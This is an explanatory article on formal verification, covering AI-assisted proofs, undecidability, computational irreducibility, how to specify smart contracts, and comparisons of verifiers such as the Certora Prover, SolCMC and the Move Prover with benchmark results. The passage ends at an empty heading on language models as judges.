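On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument greatly, and on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed his checks.

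A machine that correctly tests the inequality will therefore run forever. But the machine itself must also be checked, because a mistake in its table could make it halt for an unrelated reason. BusyBeaverWiki marks the 95-state version as not independently verified. By contrast, a Lean proof shows that another machine, with 25 states, does what its designer intended. That machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

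The length of a program is a poor guide to the length of its proof. The table for a 95-state Turing machine that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture fits on a page, but the shortest published proof that such a search never ends has tens of thousands of lines. A one-state machine that keeps moving right also runs forever, and proving this takes one sentence. Yedidia and Aaronson point out that once someone proves a conjecture of this kind, the one-state machine can replace the search.

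Checking many cases can take more space than proving all of them. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean project that verified the Riemann hypothesis only for a limited range of values, up to height 10^8. The library had 240 million lines, or 66 million without comments and blank lines, and took more than 240,000 processor hours to build.

No formula can calculate, from a program's length, an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof that the program runs forever. If one existed, a tool could check every text up to that limit and determine which programs have such a proof, but that question is also undecidable.

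The standard axioms of set theory cannot prove whether some machines halt, such as one that searches for a contradiction in those axioms. Yedidia and Aaronson built such a machine with 7,910 states, which runs forever if a certain stronger set theory is consistent. By October 2026, Vladimir Reshetnikov had reduced the number of states needed to 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki. Mathematicians can determine whether any five-state machine halts, but the standard axioms are not enough to do this for every 215-state machine. Aaronson conjectures that they are not enough even for every 20-state machine.

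### The case for irreducibility

Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common, and argues that hardly any behaviour that looks complex to people can have a simple theory. Many of his examples are cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. Some of these are universal, meaning they can imitate any computer. Wolfram reasons that a universal system can also imitate any device built to predict it, so a device that always computed the outcome faster than the system would have to compute faster than itself.

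This argument rules out a shortcut that works for every starting pattern, but there may still be a shortcut for a particular pattern. Matthew Cook proved that the automaton Rule 110 is universal, yet a row of zeros under Rule 110 stays a row of zeros.

The definition also needs a precise meaning of "almost as many steps". A program could store the results for every block of 16 cells and use them to advance several steps at once. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on how large a saving the definition allows.

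Proofs that a given natural process is irreducible are rare. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems cannot be solved much faster than by a known method, but they constructed those problems for the proof. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that if many processors working together could predict Rule 110 dramatically faster than by running it, they could get a similar speedup on every problem that has an efficient step-by-step algorithm. Most theorists doubt that such a speedup is possible for every one of these problems, but nobody has ruled it out.

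Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, sets each cell to "left xor (centre or right)", where xor gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from a single 1, the middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any obvious pattern. In 2019, Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer to whether finding the nth value must take at least about n steps. In his book 17 years earlier, he wrote only that another automaton's behaviour "appears to be computationally irreducible". A program can appear irreducible just because nobody has found a shortcut yet, as was true of the eleven machines for which the DeepMind system found shortcuts.

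### What can still be proved about unpredictable code

Suppose that Rule 30 really is irreducible. One can still prove a great deal about a program that simulates it. Here `row` and `next` are arrays with W cells each, numbered from 0 to W − 1:

```
repeat T times:
    for i from 1 to W − 2:
        next[i] := row[i−1] xor (row[i] or row[i+1])
    swap row and next
```

The program never reads or writes outside its arrays. Since i lies between 1 and W − 2, i − 1 is at least 0 and i + 1 is at most W − 1. The proof doesn't depend on the contents of the cells, so it holds even though they are unpredictable. If the loop's upper limit were W − 1, an automatic verifier would report that the program reads the nonexistent cell W when i = W − 1. The program also always ends, after T × (W − 2) updates.

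Some facts about the pattern are provable. Starting from a single 1, the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step until it reaches the edge of the array, and its outermost cells are always 1. On the left, the rule gives 0 xor (0 or 1) = 1, and on the right it gives 1 xor (0 or 0) = 1. The value of the middle cell after a million steps is harder to prove, but a proof assistant could run the simulation as part of the proof, as Coq did with the five-state machines. Irreducibility would mean that this proof takes about as much computation as the run itself.

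Cryptographers want this kind of unpredictability. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and its designers try to leave no shortcut for finding a message with a given value. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces a 256-bit value. It pads the message, splits it into 512-bit blocks, and scrambles each block in 64 rounds of additions, shifts and other simple operations. A 1,000-byte message fills 16 blocks, so it takes exactly 1,024 rounds.

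In 2015 Andrew Appel proved in Coq that a widely used C implementation of SHA-256 matches the standard. Such a proof checks each operation in the code against the standard, so it doesn't require predicting any output. It would catch a program that rotated a number by six places where the standard requires seven, even though the wrong output would look as random as the right one.

The proof does not establish that SHA-256 is secure. Two messages with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible messages than hashes. The designers intended finding such a pair to take about 2^128 attempts, but this has not been proved. MD5, an older hash function, was also meant to make finding a pair infeasible, but Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced matching pairs in 2004. Proving that a family of functions stays hard to reverse as its outputs grow longer would also settle the open question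 of P versus NP. Anyone who verifies a program that relies on a hash therefore has to assume that the hash is secure.

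## Writing down what the program must do

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to state what "correct" means for it. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) treats this work, called formal specification, as a separate field from formal verification. *WIP* (Bernardi, Dor and colleagues, 2020), a work-in-progress paper from Certora, MIT and two other universities, reported that the hardest part of verifying smart contracts was stating what a contract must satisfy. Most deployed programs have no formal specification, so a verifier has nothing to check them against.

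### From a wish to a formula

A specification usually starts as a plain-language list of things that must never happen. For the cupcake machine, these might be someone other than the owner refilling it, cupcakes appearing from nowhere, and the takings getting stuck inside.

Each entry then needs the right kind of property. The refill rule concerns a single call, so it becomes a precondition and a postcondition. The rule about cupcakes appearing from nowhere must always hold during the contract's life, so it becomes an invariant. The rule about the takings needs a liveness property. Other rules compare two runs, such as "a buyer who pays more never gets fewer cupcakes", so a tool has to analyze both runs together.

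Next, someone writes the rule in the tool's language, which forces vague words to become exact. The refill rule is easy:

{caller ≠ owner} refill(n) {the call fails}

"The token supply has a limit" takes more thought to specify because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, some contracts store the supply as a number, while in others it has to be calculated by adding up all the balances. The last step is to test the specification, because it can contain mistakes too.

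### Weak and strong properties

A weak but useful property is that no call crashes. For example, a contract that splits a prize pool equally among its members must have at least one member whenever it divides, or it will divide by zero. The property is weak because a contract that never crashes could still pay the whole pool to one member. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls rules that every program should follow universal properties, and contrasts them with rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Universal properties save work because nobody has to invent them for each contract.

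Access control limits who may do what. In the cupcake machine, only the owner may refill, but this rule doesn't limit how many cupcakes the owner can add.

Conservation of funds requires account balances to add up to the correct total. Checking this catches the faulty transfer that gave Alice 30 extra tokens, but it misses theft, because moving Alice's tokens to a thief leaves the total unchanged. A contract therefore also needs access rules.

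A specification can also be a second program, called a reference program, written to be obviously right rather than fast. Suppose an exchange contract needs the square root of n, rounded down. The reference program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns the last number whose square is at most n, which for n = 17 is 4. That loop would run out of gas on large inputs, so the contract uses a faster method, and the specification requires both programs to return the same answer for every n. matklad (2026) recommends comparing a slow version with a fast one in ordinary testing in *Finding Bugs*; a proof extends the comparison to all inputs. But if the reference program is wrong for some input, the proof can succeed only if the contract gives the same wrong answer.

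Economic soundness is the strongest of these properties and the hardest to state. Roughly, it means nobody should be able to use the contract to take value from other users unfairly. Consider a contract that lends up to 80% of the value of a borrower's tokens, valued at the price an exchange quotes. An attacker with 1,000 tokens worth $1 each trades on the exchange until the quote reaches $10, borrows $8,000 and abandons the tokens. If moving the price costs less than $7,000, the attacker makes a profit. Yet the contract didn't crash, enforced every permission, kept correct accounts and calculated the loan exactly as a reference program would. A rule against this attack has to cover the exchange and the attacker's budget as well as the contract. Rounding errors can also break economic soundness, as in the 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer.

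### Rules that many contracts share

Bernardi and colleagues proposed five rules that developers could reuse across projects. In the formal versions, "op" is an operation of the contract, and S, T and T′ hold values from before it runs. The symbol ⇒ means "implies" and ⇔ means "exactly when".

| Rule | In plain words | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Supply | Nobody can create unlimited tokens | {S = supply} op {supply − S ≥ d ⇒ supply ≤ b} |
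| Aggregated Ledger Integrity | A total matches the entries it summarises | total = sum of the entries |
| Authorized Operations | Only privileged users can run the operation | {U lacks authority} op(U) {fail} |
| Proportional Token Distribution | An exchange changes the amounts of both tokens or of neither | {T = token and T′ = token′} op {T = token ⇔ T′ = token′} |
| Robustness | A small change in the input makes only a small change in the result | {abs(in₂ − in₁) ≤ δ} op {abs(out₂ − out₁) ≤ ε}, for two runs |

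In Bounded Supply, b is the cap, and d allows small increases beyond it. If d is 0, the supply never passes b. If d is 10, an operation may add up to 9 tokens above the cap, and the rule doesn't limit how often this can happen.

The researchers checked Bounded Supply on 24 tokens with the Certora Prover, and eight failed. In two of these, the cap depended on another contract, whose return value could change. In the other six, the limit on new tokens depended on assumptions outside the blockchain. A failed rule can therefore show whom users have to trust, even if the code does what its developers wanted.

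The team also applied the five rules to three large projects, Compound, MakerDAO and Celo. In eight cases, the tool found a violation that the developers confirmed as a bug. In five, it proved that the rule held. In the other two, the researchers weren't sure that the rule applied.

Two of the bugs were in an early test version of MakerDAO's auctions. In one auction, bidders made a fixed payment and competed by accepting fewer and fewer tokens, starting from 2^256 − 1. A bidder could ask for almost that many, and if nobody went lower for an hour, the contract would create them, violating Bounded Supply. Another auction recorded an opening payment without collecting it. The developers had expected opening bids to be zero, but the code didn't enforce this, so anyone could start an auction with a nonzero bid. Checking Aggregated Ledger Integrity exposed the mistake, because the recorded payments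 could exceed the tokens the contract held. Auditors and bug hunters found both bugs independently.

### How specifications fail

A tool gives no warning when a rule is missing, and a rule that is present may be too weak. The security company CertiK gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. A function that turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1] satisfies it. The rule Proportional Token Distribution is also weak, because a swap of a million tokens for one passes by changing both amounts. Bernardi and colleagues describe the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

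Other specifications are precise but state the wrong requirement. Suppose a fund promises to charge 1% of profits, but its developers write "the fee is at most 1% of the deposit". A client who deposits $10,000 and earns $500 could then pay $100 instead of $5, and the program could still be proved to meet its specification.

Finally, the assumptions may contradict each other, in which case the tool will accept any conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example in *The proof is in the spec*, using the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system that translated the step into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

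CertiK found a less obvious contradiction while using the Move Prover, an automatic verifier for contracts in the Move language. A contract's set-up function checked that the caller's address was 0x1234, created a new coin, and stored a permission to mint more of it in the caller's account. The specification required the account to hold this permission after a successful run, and the Prover accepted it. To test the specification, CertiK replaced the line that stored the permission with one that destroyed it. The Prover accepted the broken code too, and even accepted the postcondition "false", which no run can satisfy.

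The cause was in another codebase. The set-up function called a library of the Aptos blockchain, which checks that the caller's address is the one that owns the coin's code. The library gets that address from a function named `coin_address`. For this function the Prover relied on a specification, which gave the result as 0x0 in every case because the Prover could not yet express the real value. The Prover therefore had two requirements to reconcile:

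```
caller = 0x1234    (the contract's own check)
caller = 0x0       (the library's check, according to the specification)
```

No caller can meet both, so every run aborted in the Prover's analysis. The postcondition applied only to successful runs, and there were none, so it held regardless of its content.

CertiK removed the claim about the result of `coin_address`, so the Prover had to allow for any address. The Prover could then verify the original contract. Aptos has since corrected its specification. The Prover has an option that looks for contradictory assumptions, but it found this problem only when combined with another option, which treats a function that always aborts as a contradiction. CertiK now uses both options routinely, but warns that they miss some contradictions.

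### Testing the specification

CertiK found the problem by inserting a bug on purpose, and the same check works on any specification. Suppose the only rule for a token transfer is that the total stays the same. If we delete the line that reduces the sender's balance, the proof fails. But if we swap the sender and the receiver, so that sending tokens to Bob takes them from him, the proof still succeeds. We therefore add a rule that when Alice sends Bob n tokens, her balance falls by n and his rises by n. A version that also moves five tokens from Carol to Dave still satisfies both rules, so we add a third rule that nobody else's balance changes.

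A change that passes doesn't always reveal a gap, because some changes don't affect what the program does. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii dealt with this when testing Alive2, a tool that checks whether compiler optimizations are correct. They made small random changes to programs, ran the old and new versions, and kept only the pairs that gave different results. If Alive2 accepted such a pair, it had missed an error.

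Another check is to ask the tool for an example that satisfies all the assumptions and reaches the end of the code. No such example exists in the Move case or the 3^x = 5 case. If the tool finds one, someone should still look at it. When every example the tool can find is a transfer of zero tokens, the assumptions can all be true together, but the proof covers almost nothing.

People can also test a specification on outputs they already know to be right or wrong. For the input [3, 1, 3], a sorting specification should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject [1, 1, 3]. "The output is in order" is too weak because it accepts both, while "each number is larger than the one before" is too strict because it rejects both. This check needs no proof, so it can come first. It would expose the mistaken fund fee only if the person choosing the examples knew what the fund had promised.

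### Rules that nobody wrote down

Programmers often have rules in mind that they never record. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studied violations of such rules, known as logic bugs. These bugs are hard to find automatically because the program usually keeps running and gives a wrong result. Almost all the vulnerabilities in an earlier Anthropic study of smart contracts came from logic bugs.

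The December study compared four ways for an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, to find 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model received the unfixed code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It succeeded if any input gave different results in the old and fixed versions. Each method had three runs per bug. In "blind" trials the model had to work out the violated rule from the code, while in "informed" trials the researchers supplied it.

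| Method | What the model does | Found blind | Found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | Reads the code looking for flaws | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | Tries to prove the code correct and investigates where the argument fails | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | Uses an engine that follows the code with symbols in place of inputs | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | Helps to test the program with very many generated inputs | 0 | 1 |

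Symbolic execution did worse than the table suggests, because the model found the 13 bugs credited to it by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. No proof checker has verified the informal proofs, so they can reveal bugs but can't establish that there are none.

Once the model had the rule, it found all 21 bugs through informal proofs, up from eight. This suggests that much of the difficulty was working out the rule. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since a rule that the code is known to violate also hints at where to look. The sample is also small, and Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models remember some of the old bugs. This complicates comparisons between models, such as the blind code review in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

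The runs found 316 other bugs, and memorization cannot explain the 127 that were previously unknown. Informal proofs also revealed more than 100 errors in the Linux kernel's checker for eBPF programs. One of them, present since 2020, let dangerous memory reads through because the checker misapplied a pointer rule to a 32-bit comparison. Claude found several dozen errors in the Rust compiler, including one that lets a five-line program read memory it has already released. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this error was more than seven years old. The main rule for both the checker and the compiler was already clear: any program they accept should be safe to run.

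### When only people can judge the result

Some software requirements have no agreed definition. A user interface should be clear, for example, but people disagree about what is clear. One can still specify parts of an interface, such as "pressing Cancel never sends a payment" or a minimum contrast between text and background. If a wallet app shows only the first four and last four characters of an address, a proof could establish that it always shows the right eight. But attackers create addresses that match a familiar one in those places, and a user may then pay the wrong person. Whether eight characters are enough depends on how carefully people read. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification fits its purpose usually depends on the outside world, so a better programming language can do little to ensure that it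 does.

In other cases the right answer exists but nobody knows it. Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, wrote a program that reads a food journal and lists foods that might be causing the user's symptoms. Because neither Leth nor the user knew which foods were responsible, Leth made up journals in which one food caused the symptoms and checked whether the program found it. This tests the program only on the kinds of journal Leth thought to invent.

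When the user does know what they want, they can confirm the specification themselves, provided they can read it. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a system called Astrogator for this purpose. It checks AI-written programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. The specification is a formal query that resembles English:

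```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" makes clear which machine holds the files. When the researchers asked six language models to copy a file from one path to another, they meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer. The query also leaves out details that a user may be unable to judge, such as the name each operating system uses for the software package "numpy", which a database supplies.

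A query still leaves some choices open. If the user asks for a copy of a code repository, one program may install git first, while another assumes it is already installed. A good query allows every program the user would accept, but it may also allow others, so a proof that a program satisfies the query does not show that the user would accept it. Astrogator can work out what a program adds or assumes beyond the query, so that the user can judge those choices. The evaluation left out this step and accepted any program that satisfied its query.

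On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures don't measure how well users spot a wrong query. The researchers left translating English into queries for later work, though they expect language models to be able to do it. They think the approach suits specialised languages best, because a database can cover most of what such a language deals with.

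### Cheap proofs and costly specifications

Tolmach and Klaus, writing for the software verification company Runtime Verification, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specification and modelling. They agree that the new methods find real bugs. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, had Claude translate one of the company's software kits into Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. But a proof checker can't determine whether a model like this Lean translation matches the code, or whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

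Models don't always match the program they are meant to describe. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to write a model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program. Specifications have a similar problem. One AI agent's Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time.

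Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a mechanical translator, based on a formal definition of the programming language, to keep the model close to the code. If the translator contains a mistake, fixing one rule corrects the translation of every program. It takes less work to check the model by running it and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, but this can miss differences.

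Runtime Verification has a commercial interest in this argument, but independent evidence supports much of it. Bernardi and colleagues named specification as the hardest part in 2020, before AI wrote most of the proofs, so AI may not have created the difficulty. The argument is weakest for universal properties such as memory safety, which people can define once for a whole programming language. Contracts can also reuse some rules, such as Bounded Supply, and Bernardi and colleagues expected costs to fall as projects shared more of them. Economic rules are harder to share because they depend on what each contract sells, where it gets its prices and what its users have agreed to.

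## Proving a small contract with an automatic tool

The token transfer that gave Alice 30 extra tokens has a real counterpart. In September 2020 an attacker used the same mistake to take about $8 million from the lending platform bZx. Milo, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework*, reprint the four lines responsible. In simplified notation, they are:

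```
s := balance[from]
r := balance[to]
balance[from] := s − n
balance[to] := r + n
```

The contract cancels the transfer if the subtraction would go below zero or the sum would not fit in 256 bits. Audits by PeckShield and CertiK had missed the bug. According to The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*, the attacker returned the money after getting caught.

### From the code to a formula

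We want to prove that a transfer leaves the total of all balances unchanged. The formula can't list every balance, because a contract may have any number of accounts. But the total changes only when the code writes a balance, so a tool can keep a running total and, at each write, add the new value and subtract the old one. The Certora Prover has a feature for this, which *Formally Verifying a Real World Smart Contract* (Mota, Yang and Teixeira, 2023) uses in a rule that the shares in an investment contract add up.

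The claim is then:

{0 ≤ n ≤ balance[from]} transfer {total = total before the call}

Let B be the balances before the call and B′ the balances after the first write.

```
s = B[from]
r = B[to]
B′ = B, except that B′[from] = s − n

change from the first write:     (s − n) − B[from] = −n
change from the second write:    (r + n) − B′[to]
both changes together:           r − B′[to]
```

The tool negates the postcondition and uses the solver to search for values that satisfy these equations, the precondition, and r − B′[to] ≠ 0. If the two accounts differ, the first write did not change the receiver's balance, so B′[to] is still r and the total does not change. If they are the same account, B′[to] is r − n, and the total grows by n. The solver can therefore return from = to = Alice, a balance of 100 and n = 30, which leaves Alice with 130. It could also return a balance of 1 and a transfer of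 1.

We fix the code by swapping the second and third lines, so that it reads the receiver's balance after reducing the sender's. Now r = B′[to], and the solver looks for values that make B′[to] − B′[to] ≠ 0. There are none, so the rule holds for every pair of accounts and every amount. When Alice sends herself 30 tokens, the code reads 100, writes 70, reads 70 and writes 100.

The rule that the receiver's balance rises by n needs an exception, because the corrected code violates it when Alice pays herself. CertiK's standard token rules therefore treat ordinary transfers and self-transfers separately.

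A counterexample can also be impossible in practice. The token in a RareSkills tutorial skips the overflow check on the receiver's balance because all the balances together can't exceed the largest 256-bit number. A tool that considers every imaginable starting state doesn't apply this limit. It may give the sender 1 token and the receiver 2^256 − 1, transfer 1, and report that the receiver's balance has wrapped round to 0. The user then has to state the limit on the total as an invariant and prove it separately.

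### Four verifiers

Users write their rules in a separate file, and the Certora Prover checks them against the contract's bytecode on Certora's servers. As Mota and colleagues describe, it translates the bytecode into a simpler language, removes variables that don't affect the rule, and sends the resulting formula to several solvers. A rule usually covers one call, or a few in a row, from any starting state the user hasn't excluded.

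SolCMC is part of the Solidity compiler. Users add assertions to the contract, and the tool checks whether any sequence of transactions can make one fail. It describes the reachable states with rules such as "any state that a transfer produces from a reachable state is also reachable". A solver, either Z3 or Eldarica, then looks for a set of states that satisfies these rules and in which no assertion fails. If the solver finds such a set, the assertions hold after any number of transactions.

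Halmos, from the investment firm a16z, runs bytecode with symbols in place of inputs and stored values, and follows the possible branches up to a limit. Its users write properties as Solidity tests. Move Prover users write preconditions and postconditions next to their code and are meant to run the tool routinely as they work.

| Tool | Loops | Calls to unknown code | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
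| Certora Prover | Copies the body, once by default | Assumes that the call can change other contracts but not the caller, unless the user supplies a summary | Integers with 256-bit limits; approximates operations on single bits by default |
| SolCMC | Searches for an invariant | Assumes that the call can do anything, including call back | Integers with limits |
| Halmos | Copies the body up to a limit | Runs the code of contracts that the test sets up | 256-bit values, bit by bit |
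| Move Prover | Uses an invariant from the user | Mostly avoids the problem, because Move fixes which code a call runs | Integers with limits; the contract aborts on overflow |

### Loops

Certora's *Loop Unrolling* explains the choice with a function that copies a number slowly:

```
i := 0
j := 0
while i < n:
    j := j + 1
    i := i + 1
return j
```

Suppose the tool makes two copies of the loop's body, and we ask it to prove the false rule "the result is always less than 5". In the default "pessimistic" mode, the rule fails because n = 3 needs a third copy. In "optimistic" mode, the tool ignores every n above 2 and accepts the rule. But pessimistic mode also rejects the true rule "the result is n", which optimistic mode accepts, so users who want fewer false alarms have an incentive to choose the mode that can miss bugs. Certora's Prover treats hashes of data of unknown length similarly.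 The user sets a maximum length and chooses whether the Prover checks or assumes that the data stays within it.

More copies of the loop body also take longer to check. If the body contains one if-statement, each copy can double the number of paths through the code, so 20 copies can create about a million paths. *Formally Verifying Loops* (Schaffranek, 2024) calls copying an incomplete yet practical solution.

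An invariant lets us prove the result for every n, and for the copying function we can use "j = i and i ≤ n". OtterSec (2022) describes how the Move Prover checks an invariant, based on the tool's source code. The tool first confirms that the invariant holds when the loop starts, which is true here because i and j are both 0. It then discards the values of all variables that the loop changes, a step called havoc, and assumes only the invariant. If i < n, one more round adds 1 to both i and j, so they stay equal and i is still at most n. When the loop stops, i is no longer below n, so i and j both equal n.

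The invariant has to include everything the rest of the proof needs. If we leave out "i ≤ n", the tool must allow for a loop that stops with n = 3 and i = j = 7, and it will report a violation that can't happen. Runtime Verification's *Formally Verifying Loops* calls finding loop invariants one of the hardest problems in the field. Of the four tools it covered (the Certora Prover, Halmos, hevm and Kontrol), only Kontrol could prove properties of loops with no limit on the number of iterations. Runtime Verification makes Kontrol, but the other three tools rely on copying the loop, which supports its claim.

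### Calls to other contracts

A contract may call another to get a price or send it ether. The other contract may not exist yet, and its author may be an attacker. A verifier can assume that the call could change any state and return any value. This assumption can't hide a bug, but it discards everything the verifier had established about the balances.

Certora's *The Methods Block* lists several weaker assumptions, called summaries. One assumes that a call can return any value but changes nothing, which is safe for functions that only read data. Another assumes that the call always returns a fixed value, such as 0. A third assumes that the call can change every contract except the caller. *Working with Multiple Contracts* explains that this is Certora's default for unknown functions that can write data. The default assumes that there is no reentrancy, in which the called contract calls back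 before the first call has finished.

*Towards Benchmarking of Solidity Verification Tools* (Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024) shows how that can hide a bug. Its example contract stores a number that anyone can change by calling the function `set`. Another function, `callwrap`, calls the contract at an address the user chooses. The Certora Prover accepted the rule "`callwrap` leaves the number unchanged", which is false because the called contract can itself call `set`.

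SolCMC avoided this mistake, but when the researchers tested it on a contract with a guard against such callbacks, it wrongly accepted the rule that `callwrap` leaves the contract's ether balance unchanged. The balance can increase because the called contract can trigger the destruction of a third contract, which sends its remaining ether to the first without calling any of the first contract's functions.

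SolCMC's cautious treatment of calls also produces false alarms. In one test, a small contract held a number that started at 0 and could only become 1. A second contract created the first and asserted that the number was at most 1. SolCMC reported a possible violation even though the code of both contracts was available. Users can set SolCMC to trust the called code, but with that setting it took about eight minutes to find a false assertion in these few lines.

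### Arithmetic and timeouts

The transfer needs only addition and subtraction. When a contract also multiplies balances by prices and the solver times out, a tool may replace the product x × y with an unknown number that meets a few conditions, such as being 0 when x is 0. If the rule holds for every such number, it holds for the real product. If it fails for some of them, the solver may report a violation that depends on a wrong product, such as 3 × 4 = 13.

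Users can also replace a function that is slow to analyse with a summary of its result. For instance, a square-root function could be summarised as returning any r with r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². This makes the rest of the proof easier, but someone still has to prove that the real function satisfies the summary. If it returns the wrong root for even one value of n, the proof of the whole contract rests on a false assumption.

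A simplification may cause false alarms if it adds behaviour the contract can't have, and it may hide bugs if it leaves out real behaviour. Certora's *Prover Approximations* warns users about hidden bugs.

| Simplification | May cause false alarms | May hide bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from any state, reachable or not | Yes | No |
| Assuming an unknown call can do anything | Yes | No |
| Assuming an unknown call can't change the caller | Yes, if it allows impossible results | Yes, if the called code calls back |
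| Copying a loop and reporting longer runs | Yes | No |
| Copying a loop and ignoring longer runs | No | Yes |
| Replacing a product with a less precise description | Yes | No, if the description is true |
| Ignoring ether that arrives outside the contract's functions | No | Yes |
| Ignoring gas limits | Yes, if the called code has too little gas to do harm | Yes, if a call runs out of gas |

### How often the tools are right

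In their 2024 benchmark, Bartoletti and colleagues ran SolCMC and the Certora Prover on 323 tasks, each consisting of a contract and a property it should satisfy. They wrote several versions of every contract, some with deliberate bugs, and worked out by hand whether each version satisfied the property.

| Result | Certora Prover | SolCMC with Z3 | SolCMC with Eldarica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property not expressible | 60 | 153 | 153 |
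| No answer | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Correctly accepted | 97 | 86 | 88 |
| Correctly rejected | 94 | 49 | 54 |
| False alarm | 65 | 11 | 16 |
| Missed violation | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Score | 176 | 165 | 90 |

Tools earned 2 points for a definite correct answer and 1 for a tentative one. They lost 8 points for a definite false alarm and 16 for a missed violation. The researchers treated all of Certora's rejections as tentative, because its counterexamples may start from unreachable states, so Certora lost no points for its 65 false alarms. The order of the top two tools depends on these scoring choices. With a 19-point penalty for each missed violation, SolCMC with Z3 would have won by 159 to 155.

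About 7% of the properties that Certora accepted were false, compared with about 2% for SolCMC with Z3. About 41% of the properties that Certora rejected were true. But Certora could express many more properties than SolCMC, and its users can remove false alarms by adding invariants.

Results on small test contracts may also overstate how well SolCMC works on larger ones. From April to September 2022, Mota and colleagues tried more than a dozen tools in search of one that could verify Sandclock, an investment contract with 3,997 lines of code. Four needed an older version of Solidity, and two ran for hours without giving a result. Halmos, then very new, stopped with an error. Verismart reported that a variable equalled 1 at one point and 0 at another, with no assignment in between. The Solidity compiler's SMTChecker, which includes SolCMC, rejected even the assertion "true", and the team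 had to cut the code to 1,663 lines before SMTChecker proved one property.

Only the Certora Prover worked on the real contract. It found, for example, that a user who withdrew 1,000 tokens might receive slightly less because of rounding. The team still had to write extra code to pass complicated data to the Prover. Their experience is good evidence that a tool can work on small examples and fail on a real contract, but weak evidence about which tool is best today, because they used 2022 versions of the tools on a single contract.

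Contracts that follow a common standard are easier to verify because many of them can share the same rules. CertiK checked more than 300 contracts that use ERC-20, Ethereum's standard interface for tokens. CertiK's *Challenges Encountered In the Formal Verification of ERC-20 Contracts* describes a token that could suspend transfers for certain addresses. The tool reported four violations, because the standard rules require a transfer to succeed when the sender has enough tokens. CertiK's reviewers marked these as false alarms, although buyers may want to know that a token can freeze accounts. Reviewers also inspect a contract by hand when the tool gives no answer, so a project can pass the audit without a proof of every rule.

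### What the contract language changes

*Formal Verification in Solidity and Move* (Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, 2025) compares the Certora Prover with the Move Prover on 66 properties, using three contracts written in both languages. One contract is a bank that lets users deposit and withdraw money. In Solidity, its record of what each user owns is a list of numbers, and someone has to prove that they add up to no more than the ether in the bank. In Move, the record holds the coins themselves. The language doesn't allow a program to copy or lose a coin, so this property needs no separate proof.

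The bZx mistake would be hard to make in such a program, because Alice's 30 coins have to leave her account before they can return, though the code that defines the coin must still do its arithmetic correctly.

Move also makes it easier to predict the effect of a call. In the study's price-betting contract, the payout depends on a price oracle, a contract that returns a token's price. Certora could check the rule "nobody wins if the price is too low" only after the user specified which oracle to assume. In Move, the verifier could determine which code would run.

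Certora's language could express more properties than the Move Prover's, though. It can require that two deposits have the same effect as one deposit of the combined amount, and it can detect a function that changes a security key and restores it before finishing. The researchers couldn't express either property in the Move Prover. Neither tool could express the rule that users can always withdraw their money through some sequence of calls. The researchers conclude that Move is better suited to verification, which seems right for ownership and transfers.

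### Language models as judges

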